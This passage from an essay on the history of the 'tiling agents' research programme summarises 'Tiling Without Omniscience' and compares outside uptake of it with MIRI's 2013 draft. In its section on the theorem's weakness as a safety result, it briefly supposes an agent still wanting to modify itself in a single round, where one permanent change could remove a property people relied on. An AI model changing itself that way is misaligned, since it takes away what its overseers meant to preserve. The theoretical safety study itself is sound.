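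The home page doesn't mention Demski. It lists two projects on other questions about agents with the mentoring programme SPAR, but doesn't name a mentor. *Tiling Without Omniscience* cites both of Demski's recent papers and uses a theory of learning agents that he developed with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. None of this indicates that Demski worked with the page's owner, though it doesn't rule out some contact.

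The paper addresses the weakness that Demski and colleagues pointed out. It drops the assumption that the agent knows the value of its later choice and allows the agent to fall short of the best pair's value by some amount ε. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the example above, doubt about the later choice creates a shortfall of 8 − 7.7 = 0.3, exactly what the agent thinks it would gain by modifying itself.

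The paper then shows that this shortfall shrinks as the agent learns. The agent repeatedly chooses a pair of actions and sees the reward. It uses hypotheses that each recommend a pair and promise a certain reward, and it drops those that don't deliver the reward they promise. If some hypothesis recommends the best pair and promises only slightly less than the pair's true value, the agent can't keep doing much worse, and its average shortfall goes to zero. The paper treats mistakes about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure similarly.

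At first, the argument also requires the agent's actions in the two situations to be statistically independent. The paper offers two ways to drop this condition. The agent can restrict itself to cases where its chosen action is the best response to anything it might do in the other situation, but it may then miss the best outcome overall. Or it can commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, while experimenting less and less often. With enough experiments it finds the best pair, and no self-modification can improve on that. It doesn't have to try any irreversible modification, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets it learn the same thing by pretending.

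Experiments had broken the proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. The new theorem allows them because it covers only the average over a very long run, in which rare experiments make no difference. Covering only the average is also its main weakness as a safety result. An agent whose average wish to modify itself goes to zero may still want to modify itself on the tenth round, and one permanent change could remove the property people cared about. The theorem also keeps Limited Self-Modification, so each change affects only one later choice. Its author lists weakening this restriction as an open problem, particularly for a successor that learns separately and has its own beliefs.

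### How the response compares with 2013

As of early December 2026, no later public work seems to extend these results. *Understanding Trust* therefore drew one probable outside extension in the roughly 15 months to June 2026. The 2013 draft also drew one over a similar period, Weaver's paper, which appeared the same year. The newer extension is a somewhat better example of outside work, because Weaver had attended a MIRI workshop.

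The newer papers need far less proof theory, yet the early response to them was no larger, which counts against the view that proof theory was the main thing keeping people out. The comparison is rough, because in 2013 MIRI could offer workshops and jobs, while in 2025 the programme depended largely on Demski. It also rests on only one extension on each side, so a single unnoticed paper would change the result.

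The case for small subproblems is slightly stronger here. Demski and colleagues identified one assumption as too strong, and the one apparent outsider worked on that assumption. Weaver had also answered a specific question from the draft he read. But two cases don't show how many other people would have taken up well-defined questions if more had been available.

The restart is a weaker test of whether doubts about relevance kept people away. It answers the objection that real AI systems don't act on proofs. But its agents are still idealised, and Demski and colleagues expect even their next theorems to be "woefully unrealistic". A machine-learning researcher who ignored the waterfalls because they had nothing to do with neural networks could ignore Theorem 3 for much the same reason.
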